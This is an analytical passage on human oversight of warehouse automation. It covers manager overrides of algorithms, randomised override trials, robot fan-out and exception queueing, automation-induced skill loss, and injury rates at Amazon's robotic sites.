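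In the same retail data, giving managers discretion did harm when they faced pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with the company's goals. The Amazon managers who kept spare staff to protect their own areas' figures fit this pattern.

People can also override the software at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the field study of shop managers, calls this a "compliance trap". Managers departed most from the recommended orders when the software was accurate, sometimes by ordering when it recommended no order. They complied more when demand was hard to forecast, which was when their own judgement would have been most useful. The study attributes this to people relying on software for difficult tasks and on themselves for easy ones.

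*Putting a human in the loop* similarly found that participants in an experiment were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and made smaller changes to them. If warehouse managers behave the same way, they will adjust staffing on an ordinary afternoon but accept a bad plan during a breakdown. But *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge (2022)* cites research on a child-abuse hotline in which analysts overrode the software more often when it had made a mistake.

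Evidence from government is mostly discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms (2021)* reviews studies of officials and laypeople and concludes that their overrides usually make decisions worse, even when they receive explanations of the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The bail results may be too pessimistic for warehouses, because a judge has never seen most defendants before, while a warehouse manager sees the same conveyor every day and soon learns whether her decision worked.

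### Algorithm aversion

Some people override software because they distrust it. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than the person would. Managers at Zalando told the researchers that they distrusted the software partly because they could not see how it reached its prices. INFORMS's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* describes both this reaction and the opposite one, in which employees follow software because disagreeing feels professionally risky. The same person might react either way, depending on whether anyone tracks her overrides.

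Letting people change an algorithm's recommendations can make them more willing to use it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, the share of participants who preferred an algorithm rose by seven percentage points if they could check and adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. This trade-off matters most when people can choose whether to use the software. A warehouse can require its use, so the benefit of allowing changes may be smaller there, but a manager who resents the software can still find ways to avoid using it.

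### Measuring the software without enforcing it everywhere

Amazon's planners were partly right to claim that nobody could measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people had to follow its recommendations, because the outcomes of rejected recommendations remain unknown. This selection problem, as statisticians call it, also distorts estimates of the overrides' value.

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 staffing plans in a month. Packages are on average 10 minutes late after the 800 plans that managers accept, and 25 minutes late after the 200 they override. Managers may override mainly on bad afternoons, when a jam would have delayed packages whatever they did, so we can't conclude from these averages that overrides add 15 minutes. The table shows two possibilities that fit the same records.

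| Average delay | If overrides help | If overrides hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 800 accepted plans | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 200 overridden plans, as recorded | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| The same 200 if the company had enforced the software's plan | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All 1,000 with overrides | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| All 1,000 with the software's plans enforced | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |

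The company can learn which column is true by blocking a small share of overrides at random, but not by collecting more records of the same kind. Suppose managers keep requesting overrides and the system randomly blocks one request in five, or 40 of the 200. If the average delay in those 40 cases is 40 minutes, each override saves about 15 minutes. The company can also combine the blocked cases with those where managers accepted the software's decision to estimate the average delay if the software decided alone, which gives the 16 minutes in the table.

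If overrides save an average of 15 minutes, blocking 40 of them adds 600 minutes of delay in the month, on top of 13,000, but if overrides hurt, the trial reduces delay. If delays typically vary by 30 minutes around their average, 40 blocked requests give a margin of error of about 10 minutes either way. The trial could therefore detect a saving of 15 minutes but not one of five. To detect the smaller saving, the company would have to run the trial for several months or block more requests.

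The trials at Zalando and the car-parts retailer used this principle. The companies recorded what people wanted to do, then ignored some of those choices at random. So a company needs to enforce only some of the software's decisions that people reject, and sometimes none. Angelova and colleagues developed methods that compare decisions already made, without overruling any judge. These methods depend on assumptions about how the cases differ, and randomisation largely avoids those assumptions.

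### What to randomise

Blocking individual requests works badly for linked staffing moves, because the company may end up testing a plan that nobody proposed. Randomising whole shifts across the building would work better. A backlog from the morning may still distort the afternoon's result, so randomising whole days may be safer.

Products can interfere with one another too. A customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another, so Zalando grouped similar items and randomised the groups. Storage space causes a similar problem. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials with many products sold over many periods, and notes that companies rarely use randomised experiments for stock decisions.

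Suppose a building holds 200 pallets and planners order 100 of each of two products, while the software wants 110 of each. If the company enforces the software's order for the first product only, 90 pallets of space remain for the second. The second product then runs out more often, which makes the software look better than the planners. But if the company enforced both orders, the two products would have to share the same 200 pallets, and the advantage would disappear. Randomly assigning whole buildings to the software or the planners avoids this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare. A company with 20 buildings could instead switch each one between the two methods from month to month.

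People may also behave differently during a trial. Zalando could hide the pilot from category managers, but a shift manager will notice if five people leave packing against her wishes. She may stop making requests, or make careless ones because the system might block them anyway. The company could reduce this effect by telling managers how the trial works and leaving blocked requests out of their appraisals. It should also exempt any request that concerns danger to a worker. The trial then couldn't measure the value of those overrides, but measuring it wouldn't justify blocking them.

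A trial of this length is unlikely to include a rare, very costly failure. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. If such an error happens once every two years, a two-week trial has about a 2% chance of including it. Even if overrides reduce profit in ordinary weeks, a company may still need someone who can stop the software.

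### Designs between free override and none

Most managers seem to want people and software to share decisions. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* reports a 2026 survey by RELEX, which sells planning software, in which 54% of retail and manufacturing leaders preferred software to make recommendations and people to make the final decision. Only 10% would trust software to decide on its own. Besides having people approve every recommendation, companies can combine the two by restricting overrides without abolishing them.

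A company can ask people to give a reason when they override the software. This takes little effort and helps separate knowledge of the warehouse floor from habit, particularly alongside random enforcement. In the staffing example, suppose that 50 of the 200 requests cite a jam and save 45 minutes each, while the other 150 only say "need more people" and save five. The average is still 15 minutes, but the company now has grounds to allow overrides for jams and look more closely at the rest. However, having to give a reason may deter people from overriding. Amazon's vendor managers grew reluctant to change orders once they had to justify the changes, and a manager in the middle of a breakdown has little time to write. A short list of reasons to tap would help, as would asking for explanations of bad results whether managers followed the software or overrode it.

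Another option is to limit the size of each change. In the earlier forecasting example, a merchant who was right 70% of the time raised the average squared error from 100 to 120 by moving forecasts 10 units. If the company let her move them only five, the error would be 85, lower than the software's 100. If cost rises in proportion to the error, however, the limit makes her less useful, because it raises her average error from 6 units to 8.

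A size limit also blocks the rare large correction that a person is best placed to make. With a limit of 10%, a planner who knew about the shampoo campaign could raise the stock level only from 113 bottles to 124, when the right level was 163. A fixed limit therefore suits frequent small adjustments better than large corrections for known events. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters and studied four organisations in depth, recommends limiting adjustments as a general principle, but a company can do that by making fewer adjustments or smaller ones.

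Of these designs, a limit on the number of overrides has the best evidence. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 553 workers at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 vending machines. Software decided how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to have no overrides, some to override the software freely, and some to reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

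When workers could override the software freely, stock fell by 1.95% compared with no overrides, but sales also fell by 1.19%. With the budget, stock fell by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers made better choices about which products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were growing, as at the car-parts retailer. The company did not need to change the software or retrain anyone.

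An override budget may work less well for warehouse staffing than for vending machines. Vending problems are probably spread over many machines, but a conveyor failure can make ten staffing recommendations wrong in one afternoon. A manager with two overrides per shift would run out when she most needed them. She might also save them for an emergency that never came. The company could let her carry unused overrides forward, or exempt equipment failures from the limit. It would also need to test how many overrides to allow, since the vending trial provides no evidence that two is right for a warehouse.

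Zalando's trials suggest another design, in which software predicts how well each override will do and blocks the ones it expects to do badly. Huelden and colleagues believe the software can recognise a better price than its own because Zalando's safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, stop the algorithm from choosing some prices that it predicts would be profitable. Managers may go beyond these limits, and when one sets such a price, the software predicts that it will do well.

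This filter would be risky where people override the software because of facts it lacks. If a manager kept her staff in place during a lull because she knew a jam had just cleared, the software would predict that her override would waste their time and block it. A filter based on the results of similar past overrides would be safer, but the company would first need random enforcement to collect those results.

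Finally, a company can use overrides to improve the software, as Alibaba did when its packing software learned to anticipate which boxes workers would choose. But if packers take larger boxes because they are tired, the software may learn to waste cardboard, and staffing software trained on the decisions of managers who hoard staff would learn to recommend hoarding. The company should therefore train the software on what happened after each override, and record the fact that prompted the override where possible. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* describes a related proposal, which gives the prediction algorithm a person's adjustment for information only she has, instead of her whole forecast. In a warehouse, a manager could report "jam cleared, packages in five minutes", and the software could use that in its next plan for every area.

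## Whether people can supervise a fleet that acts faster than they do

People can override the software only if they notice that it has gone wrong. Nobody can follow a robot fleet's individual decisions, so a supervisor has to watch for their results, such as a stopped robot or a growing queue. The number of robots she can look after depends on how often they need help, how long each case takes and how many cases come at once. She must also be able to step in after weeks of watching software that nearly always works, a difficulty that psychologists have studied for decades, but hardly ever in warehouses.

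### What supervisors do now

Briana Brager is the process assistant who sends colleagues to jams at Amazon's Tracy site, a job informally called the "quarterback". She joined Amazon as a picker about two years ago. According to IBTimes UK, she had two weeks of intensive training for the new role and then shadowed colleagues. She finds the new role less physically demanding than picking. About 200 Proteus robots move carts at the site, and other robots carry shelves and sort packages.

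This account comes from a tour that Amazon arranged for Business Insider in October 2026. It is useful evidence of what the job involves, but Amazon had an interest in showing a job that had improved. The published accounts don't include the number of alarms she handles in a shift. Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish article about the same visit, lists cases that still need a person, including damaged products, wrong labels, misplaced items and faults in the automated systems. Many of these problems start with the goods, so better robot software would not remove them.

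Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the quarterback's screens at BFI4 show the robots only as blue dots. Other employees do the physical work. Supply Chain Dive reports that "Amnesty Floor Monitors" restart robots and clear obstructions inside the fenced area where the robots run. The quarterback sees the whole building from a desk but cannot touch anything. Floor monitors can see why a robot has stopped, though they may not know what else has stopped.

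Amazon says its advanced robotics sites have roughly 30% more maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting number. If an older building had 50 such jobs, a 30% increase would add 15, in a building that may employ 3,000 people.

At a smaller site in Torrance, California, the logistics company Maersk runs a warehouse for the sportswear brand Puma with nearly 100 employees and 170 robots from AutoStore, a supplier of grid systems. The robots have 99.7% uptime, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026). If that means each robot is available 99.7% of the time, about half a robot is out of service at any moment, on average. The employees mostly load clothes into the grid and pack orders by hand, according to the newspaper.

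### How many robots one person can attend to

Researchers call the number of robots one person can attend to "fan-out". The usual formula is

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If a robot can run for 10 minutes alone and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21. The person helps one robot while the other 20 run, and the first robot needs her again by the time she has helped the other 20.

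Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, warned that the formula is incomplete. The more robots a person controls, the more she has to remember about each one, so interaction time grows with the size of the fleet. Robots can also be too crowded to move, and then adding more achieves nothing, however attentive the supervisor is.

Later tests with simulated search robots exposed a further problem. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped making progress. The result was consistently too high. Real users saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early, or gave it short, safe commands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into four parts:

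- monitoring all the robots and choosing which one to help
- recalling what that robot was doing
- working out what it should do next
- giving the command

The first two take longer as the fleet grows. Performance levelled off at about eight robots in the tests in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. A robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and a person who underestimates that ability will supervise fewer robots than the limit allows.

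Engineers still use the formula to plan fleets. *FleetScape* (2026) applied it to inspection drones that each needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking over the controls took about 38 seconds, replanning a route about 51, and a take-off after charging five. Those figures imply that one person could supervise roughly ten drones. Warehouse robots run on a mapped floor with few surprises, so they should need help far less often.

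### The exception load of a large floor

If a floor has 1,000 robots, each has one exception every eight hours, and a person takes three minutes to clear each exception, there are 3,000 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift, enough to occupy 6.25 people without a break. The fan-out, or number of robots each person can look after, is 480 ÷ 3 + 1 = 161.

These rates are assumptions, since Amazon does not publish the real ones, and the result depends heavily on them. If each robot needed help every two hours, the same floor would occupy 25 people instead of 6.25. If the original rate held but a floor monitor had to walk for three minutes before starting, the floor would occupy 12.5.

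The quarterback at the desk could reach her limit before the monitors on the floor reach theirs. With 1,000 exceptions in eight hours, an alert arrives about every 29 seconds. If she spends 15 seconds reading each one and choosing a colleague, she is busy for half her shift, but if she spends 30 seconds, she falls steadily behind. A large site therefore needs several people at the desk, or software that sends floor monitors to routine cases and leaves her the unusual ones. Such software saves her time, but she then sees fewer of the ordinary faults that might help her recognise an unusual one.

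### When exceptions arrive together

Averages don't show how long stopped robots wait, because exceptions arrive at irregular intervals even when they are unrelated. Several robots sometimes stop within a minute, and then none stop for a while. The table uses a standard queueing formula that assumes exceptions arrive at random and take three minutes on average to clear.

| People clearing exceptions | Share of time they are busy | Stopped robots that must wait | Average wait |
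|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 70% | 2 min 48 s |
| 8 | 78% | 42% | 43 s |
| 9 | 69% | 24% | 15 s |
| 10 | 63% | 13% | 6 s |

With eight people on the floor, each is idle for more than a fifth of the shift, and this idle time keeps waits short. Taking one person away makes the average wait about four times as long. A manager who sees the idle time might reasonably think seven people are enough, and staffing software built to fill idle minutes might schedule only seven.

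*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks with occasional human help, gives a similar warning. It estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) measured some waiting directly, in an experiment designed with warehouses in mind. One person guided four simulated robots in parallel as they pushed objects through clutter, and the system waited about 15 seconds on average for the person's input. Working in parallel saved a lot of the person's time, but planning was slightly slower and the success rate was lower.

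Many exceptions share a cause and occur together, which makes supervision harder. Suppose a wireless fault stops 40 robots at once and each needs the usual three minutes of a person's time, or 120 minutes in total. Ordinary exceptions already occupy the equivalent of 6.25 people, so a team of eight has 1.75 free and needs about 69 minutes to clear the extra cases. A team of ten has 3.75 free and needs 32 minutes.

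Stopped robots also block others. If every ten exceptions cause two more, the 1,000 become 1,250 and keep 7.8 people busy, so a team of eight has almost no spare capacity. The longer a robot waits, the more traffic it can hold up, so clearing exceptions late can create new ones.

When several alarms have the same cause, one remedy can sometimes clear them all. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that sending a single command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. If the quarterback can restart all 40 with one command, she may need only a few minutes. But she first has to recognise that the 40 alarms have one cause and check that nobody is standing among the robots. A screen that groups alarms by place and time would help her more than one that lists them in order of arrival.

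A person also needs time to understand what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator in charge of several drones. The predicted number she could manage fell by up to 67% when they included the time drones spent waiting for her, and the largest source of delay was her loss of situational awareness. Even when the drones ran themselves and she dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If the same reduction applied to the warehouse, each person could look after about 103 robots instead of 161, and the floor would need about ten people. Drones differ from warehouse robots in many ways, so the 36% is only a reason to treat 161 as an upper limit.

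### The ironies of automation

All these calculations assume that the supervisor knows what to do when an alarm comes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a supervisor might not. The paper is about industrial process control, where computers were taking over from people who had run plants by hand.

Her argument starts with how designers divide the work. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs. The operator's two main duties are then to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to call someone more experienced or take over.

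To take over, an operator must be skilled at controlling the process and understand it well enough to diagnose the fault. Both abilities fade without use, and good automation gives her little chance to use them. Yet she has to take over when conditions are unusual, so she needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

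Even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person cannot check in real time whether each one is correct and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A warehouse supervisor cannot tell whether robot 412 should have given way to robot 87, but she can see that the northern aisles have been slow for 20 minutes. Supervising by results will catch a fault that produces a queue, but will probably miss one that makes every trip 3% longer.

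A warehouse supervisor handles hundreds of exceptions in a shift, so she is less likely to get bored than an operator in one of Bainbridge's plants. But most of these exceptions are jams and fallen items, which give her little practice at dealing with a fault in the coordination software itself.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It also identified a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures, which can make the resulting systems less dependable.

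### What experiments have found

Over-reliance means trusting automation more than its performance justifies. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or to follow a recommendation that she could have seen was wrong.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and three co-authors combined 18 experiments that each compared people working with different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

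| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation went with better results in normal use and worse results after a breakdown. Correlations such as −0.34 measure how consistent this pattern was, so a warehouse cannot use them to estimate how many minutes it would lose.

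The researchers then looked at six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. The correlation for normal performance rose to +0.68, and the one for manual performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, so software that takes over the choice leaves them less prepared. This would matter for warehouses, because it favours a tool that forecasts a queue over one that recommends five moves. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, since the other four had no results for manual performance after a failure, so it is a weak basis for a rule until more tests are run.

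Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and most of the effects measured in those four were zero. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study, licensed nuclear operators used a full simulator of their plant. Greater automation made no difference to the operators' normal performance or workload, and improved their awareness of the situation.

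This seriously challenges the findings on normal performance and awareness. It is a weaker challenge to the findings on what happens after a failure, because only one of the five studies in their table reports manual performance after the automation broke down. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no effect, but one null result is not enough to show that professionals are unaffected.

A process assistant gets two weeks of training and some shadowing, which is more than a student gets before an experiment and much less than a nuclear operator needs for a licence. Unlike the students, she also knows the building she works in. Neither group's results therefore apply directly to her.

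A warehouse manager's other work may also affect how well she supervises the robots. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers of automated cars became less aware of the situation when they did tasks unrelated to driving. When the robots need no help, the manager will seldom sit and watch them, because she has staff to organise and trucks to load.

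None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis appears to have taken place in a warehouse. *New team mates in the warehouse* (2022) called the number of studies on how people and machines interact in warehouses "very limited". It found only 13 articles on the issues it had identified, mainly by interviewing experts. Research since then has still concentrated on the machines. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues ran four robots through six aisles of a working warehouse using 30 cameras. An operator picked each robot's destination on a camera image, and software planned the routes. The researchers reported the robots' success rates, travel times and conflicts, with human remote control as a comparison. They did not test how well one operator could supervise the automated fleet, and they kept people out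 of the test area.

The missing study would not be hard to design. A company could ask process assistants to run a simulated floor with different levels of support, introduce a fault without warning, and measure how long they take to find it. Amazon and Symbotic already have simulators of their robot traffic.

### Project Eluna: forecasts and recommendations

According to Amazon, Project Eluna, its pilot assistant for operations managers, combines historical and live data to anticipate bottlenecks and recommend solutions. A manager could learn from its forecast, for example, that sorting will be overloaded at three o'clock. If it recommends moving five people to prevent this, she may accept the recommendation without learning why sorting is about to fall behind.

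Relying too much on such a tool can make sense in the short run. Suppose Eluna makes 50 recommendations in a shift, 49 are good, and checking each one takes two minutes. The manager would spend 100 minutes to find a single bad one. If accepting it wastes an hour of work, she saves time by accepting everything. The habit does harm when a fault in the data spoils ten recommendations in a row, because by then she has stopped checking.

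The company could make checking easier. If the screen showed the queue, the forecast arrivals and the number of people assumed to be in packing, a manager could quickly notice that three of those people had gone home. It could also show how the forecast would change if a delayed truck arrived at two. She could then look for a wrong fact, which is quicker than working out the whole staffing plan herself. A fluent explanation that left out those facts might make her more confident in the plan without helping her check it.

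Amazon could also show managers the forecast but withhold the recommendation until they have sketched their own response. This would keep them in practice at making decisions, but it would take time they may not have during a breakdown, so Amazon could limit it to a few quiet shifts each month. Amazon does not appear to have published results from the Eluna pilot, so there is no public evidence on whether managers understand their buildings better with it or how often they reject its recommendations.

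### Proteus: directing robots in plain language

Amazon confined the original Proteus robot to dock areas, but the version it was piloting in its laboratories in June 2026 can travel beyond them, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. Workers can also direct the new version in ordinary language, whereas they used to need custom software to command such robots, Engadget reports.

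This shortens the last of Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time, which is giving the command. They found that when one person handled several robots, most of the effort went into noticing, recalling and deciding, and only a small part into giving the command. Suppose six of the 30 seconds in the earlier example are spent giving the command, and speech halves that. Interaction time falls to 27 seconds and fan-out rises from 21 to about 23. The main benefit is probably that more people can direct a robot, since a worker at the dock no longer needs training on the software.

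Supervision can become harder when more people give orders. If one worker asks for the carts at door 12 to go first and another asks the same for door 15, software has to rank the requests. Proteus is supposed to do this itself. The second worker sees her cart standing still and can't tell whether the robot is broken, has misinterpreted her request or is serving door 12.

A short reply before the robot sets off would give workers some understanding of its plan. A display might read "door 12 first, your cart at 14:20", and the worker could object if her truck leaves at 14:15. The quarterback would need the same information for the whole fleet. Amazon's announcement emphasises how easily workers can give instructions but, at least as Engadget and FreightWaves covered it, does not explain how workers can see or change the priority the software chose. A pilot could test whether workers understand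 the robot's plan by asking them to predict its next action and comparing their answers with what it does.

### Loss of skill

Mohammed Khan, the senior manager who spoke to Business Insider at Tracy, began as a picker 12 years ago, walking about ten miles a day through the aisles. He knows how an order gets filled without robots. Brager joined when robots already did much of the carrying. Bainbridge noticed the same generational difference in process plants. The first people to monitor the automatic systems had run the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience to rely on.

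In a warehouse, the skills at risk are mostly planning skills. Most people can learn in a morning to fetch an item from a numbered shelf. It takes longer to learn to split a day's orders among 100 pickers, or to judge which trucks can safely wait and how many people the sorting area will need in an hour. AutoFlow and its successors have taken over some of that planning, and managers who follow their recommendations get less practice at it.

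Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again. A company that expects its staffing software to fail for ten minutes a year can leave people where they are until the software is working again. Keeping the skill makes sense where an outage could last for hours, or where managers are supposed to judge the software's plans, because a manager who can't make a rough staffing plan will struggle to recognise a bad one.

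### What a building can do by hand

When the software is down, people can still unload trucks, pack goods that have already reached them and load what is ready, provided they can print labels. Picking is much harder, and how much harder depends on the building.

People can walk onto a floor with movable shelves once the robots have stopped. But one product may be spread over a hundred bins, and only the software that chose those bins has a complete record of where they are. People could pick slowly if a recent copy of that record were stored on a computer inside the building, but otherwise they would have to search. A grid like the one in Torrance would be even harder for people to pick from, because it stacks up to 175,000 boxes with no aisles between them, and robots reach them from the top.

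In a busy warehouse, even slow manual picking can greatly shorten the recovery from a software failure. If a warehouse normally runs at 90% of capacity and ships nothing during a four-hour failure, it builds up a backlog equal to 3.6 hours of work at full capacity. With only 10% of its capacity to spare, it needs 36 hours to catch up. If people can work by hand at a third of full capacity during the failure, the backlog is about 2.3 hours of work and takes about 23 hours to clear. In this example, preparing for manual work cuts the time that orders run late by about 13 hours.

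On 7 December 2021, a failure at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, also disrupted the company's own warehouses and deliveries. Workers reported that they could not scan packages or open delivery routes. In its technical account, the company traced the failure to an automated attempt to add computing capacity, which set off a surge of traffic that overloaded an internal network. The overload also deprived engineers of live monitoring data, so they had to search logs for the cause. No public account appears to describe how much work the warehouses did by hand that day.

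The monitoring failed along with the system it was supposed to monitor. A warehouse faces the same risk if its alarms, robot map and staff messages all depend on the service that fails. Radios, a printed floor plan and a stop control that works without the network would at least let people make the floor safe and talk to one another.

### When supervision is real

People need time to supervise a fast fleet, and the queueing table gives a way to check whether they have it. A company can record how long stopped robots wait for a person and how often several alarms are open at once. If waits lengthen sharply on busy days, the building has too few supervisors on those days, even if the monthly average looks acceptable. Supervising recommendations also takes time. A manager who receives a new staffing plan every three minutes but needs five minutes to judge each one does not have enough time to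 supervise them.

A supervisor also needs information that does not depend on the software she is checking or on its sensors. Suppose a faulty sensor shows a sorter handling 1,500 packages an hour when it is handling 1,200. The software's plan will look fine on a screen that uses the same sensor, but a count of packages at the truck doors would reveal the shortfall.

A process assistant needs the authority to act on the faults she can find. Being able to send colleagues to a jam helps little if the software keeps sending robots into a blocked aisle. She would need to be able to close the aisle, hold a group of orders or reduce the number of robots on the floor, without asking for permission while the queue grows. The accounts of the Tracy visit don't show which of these Brager can do. The right to stop the floor also means little if a manager will blame the assistant for every stop that turns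 out to be unnecessary.

Process assistants will not get enough practice from ordinary work. If a building has a severe deadlock twice a year and 12 assistants take turns at the desk, each can expect to handle one about every six years. By then they may have forgotten their training or left. Regular drills on a simulated floor could let each assistant handle several deadlocks a year, including some in which the alarms fail or the on-screen recommendation is wrong. Staff can also rehearse manual work for an hour in a quiet week. This would reduce throughput somewhat, but it would show whether the stock record is up to date, whether the labels print and who still knows how to plan a shift.

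## Which failures harm workers

Many injuries in an automated warehouse build up while everything runs normally, so a supervisor who watches for queues and stopped robots will miss them. Automation can hurt people by setting a pace their bodies cannot sustain, causing a collision or a fire, leaving a backlog they have to rush to clear, or assigning too few people or the wrong person to a station.

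The evidence of harm is strongest for work pace, which independent researchers have linked to injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses. Some of Amazon's own analysts reached similar conclusions. Physical failures come second. Documented accidents show that they happen, but nobody publishes a count of the people they injure. Evidence on catching up after a stoppage comes mostly from busy sales weeks, which are only partly similar. There is hardly any evidence on staffing software. This order reflects how much researchers know, so a danger near the bottom could still be serious.

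The pace of work can also harm workers when nothing malfunctions. Suppose new coordination software shortens pickers' wait between shelves. Throughput rises, robots idle less and more trucks leave on time, so the system meets every target its owners set. If a picker injures a shoulder three months later, the warehouse records the injury in a safety database that the coordination software may never use.

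### How robots change the pace of work

In a warehouse without robots, a picker's walk between shelves rests her arms. If she walks for 24 seconds between items and takes 12 seconds to find, lift and scan each one, she picks 100 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves to her, she no longer has to walk and can pick 300 an hour at the same 12 seconds per item. Her back and shoulders then make three times as many movements an hour, though each movement is no faster than before. Such repetition can cause musculoskeletal disorders, which are strains and sprains that can also come from awkward postures or heavy lifting. Amazon says these disorders account for more than half of its recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid.

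The main independent study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones. It drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

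George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains the two categories. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, make people miss work. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, often lead to lighter duties but no absence. If a conventional site has five of each, a similar robotic site would have three severe and about nine non-severe, or roughly 19% more in total. The total would fall only if more than about two thirds of the conventional site's injuries were severe.

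Burtch and colleagues argue that robots take over dangerous tasks such as heavy lifting, while the work left to people becomes faster and less varied. They attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to this faster pace. The rise was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day, which fits that explanation. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two or three times those at conventional sites. Nobody has verified these posts, and the workers who wrote them may not be typical.

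The study provides limited evidence about whether robots caused the differences in injuries. Amazon did not choose at random which buildings got robots, so buildings with and without them may differ in other ways. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on what a manager does afterward. A strained back counts as severe if the worker goes home, and as non-severe if the site finds her a seated job. If robotic sites had more light work to offer, some injuries would move from severe to non-severe without being any milder, though that alone would leave the total unchanged.

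The data also end years before Amazon announced DeepFleet or piloted its current staffing software. They are evidence about working at a pace that machines set, but they can't be used to tell whether learned traffic models make that work worse. If DeepFleet does make robots 10% more efficient, Amazon could keep the same pace with fewer robots or deliver shelves faster, and only faster delivery would put more strain on the pickers.

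### Conflicting comparisons of robotic and conventional sites

Amazon's robotic warehouses had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its non-robotic ones, according to the Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of trade unions. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites this figure and an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which found that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived.

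This is consistent with the 40% fall in severe injuries because the coalition defines serious injuries differently. It counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties, so its measure includes most of the strains that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

In 2022, Amazon reported that its robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries than its other sites, and an 18% lower rate of injuries that led to lost working time, according to GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*. iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports that the company dismisses the coalition's comparison as outdated because it uses data from 2017 to 2020. Definitions do not explain Amazon's result, but working conditions may have improved by 2022, and the non-robotic group might include more warehouses for bulky goods, where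 people lift heavier things. A fair comparison would match buildings by the goods they handle and their age.

### Project Soteria

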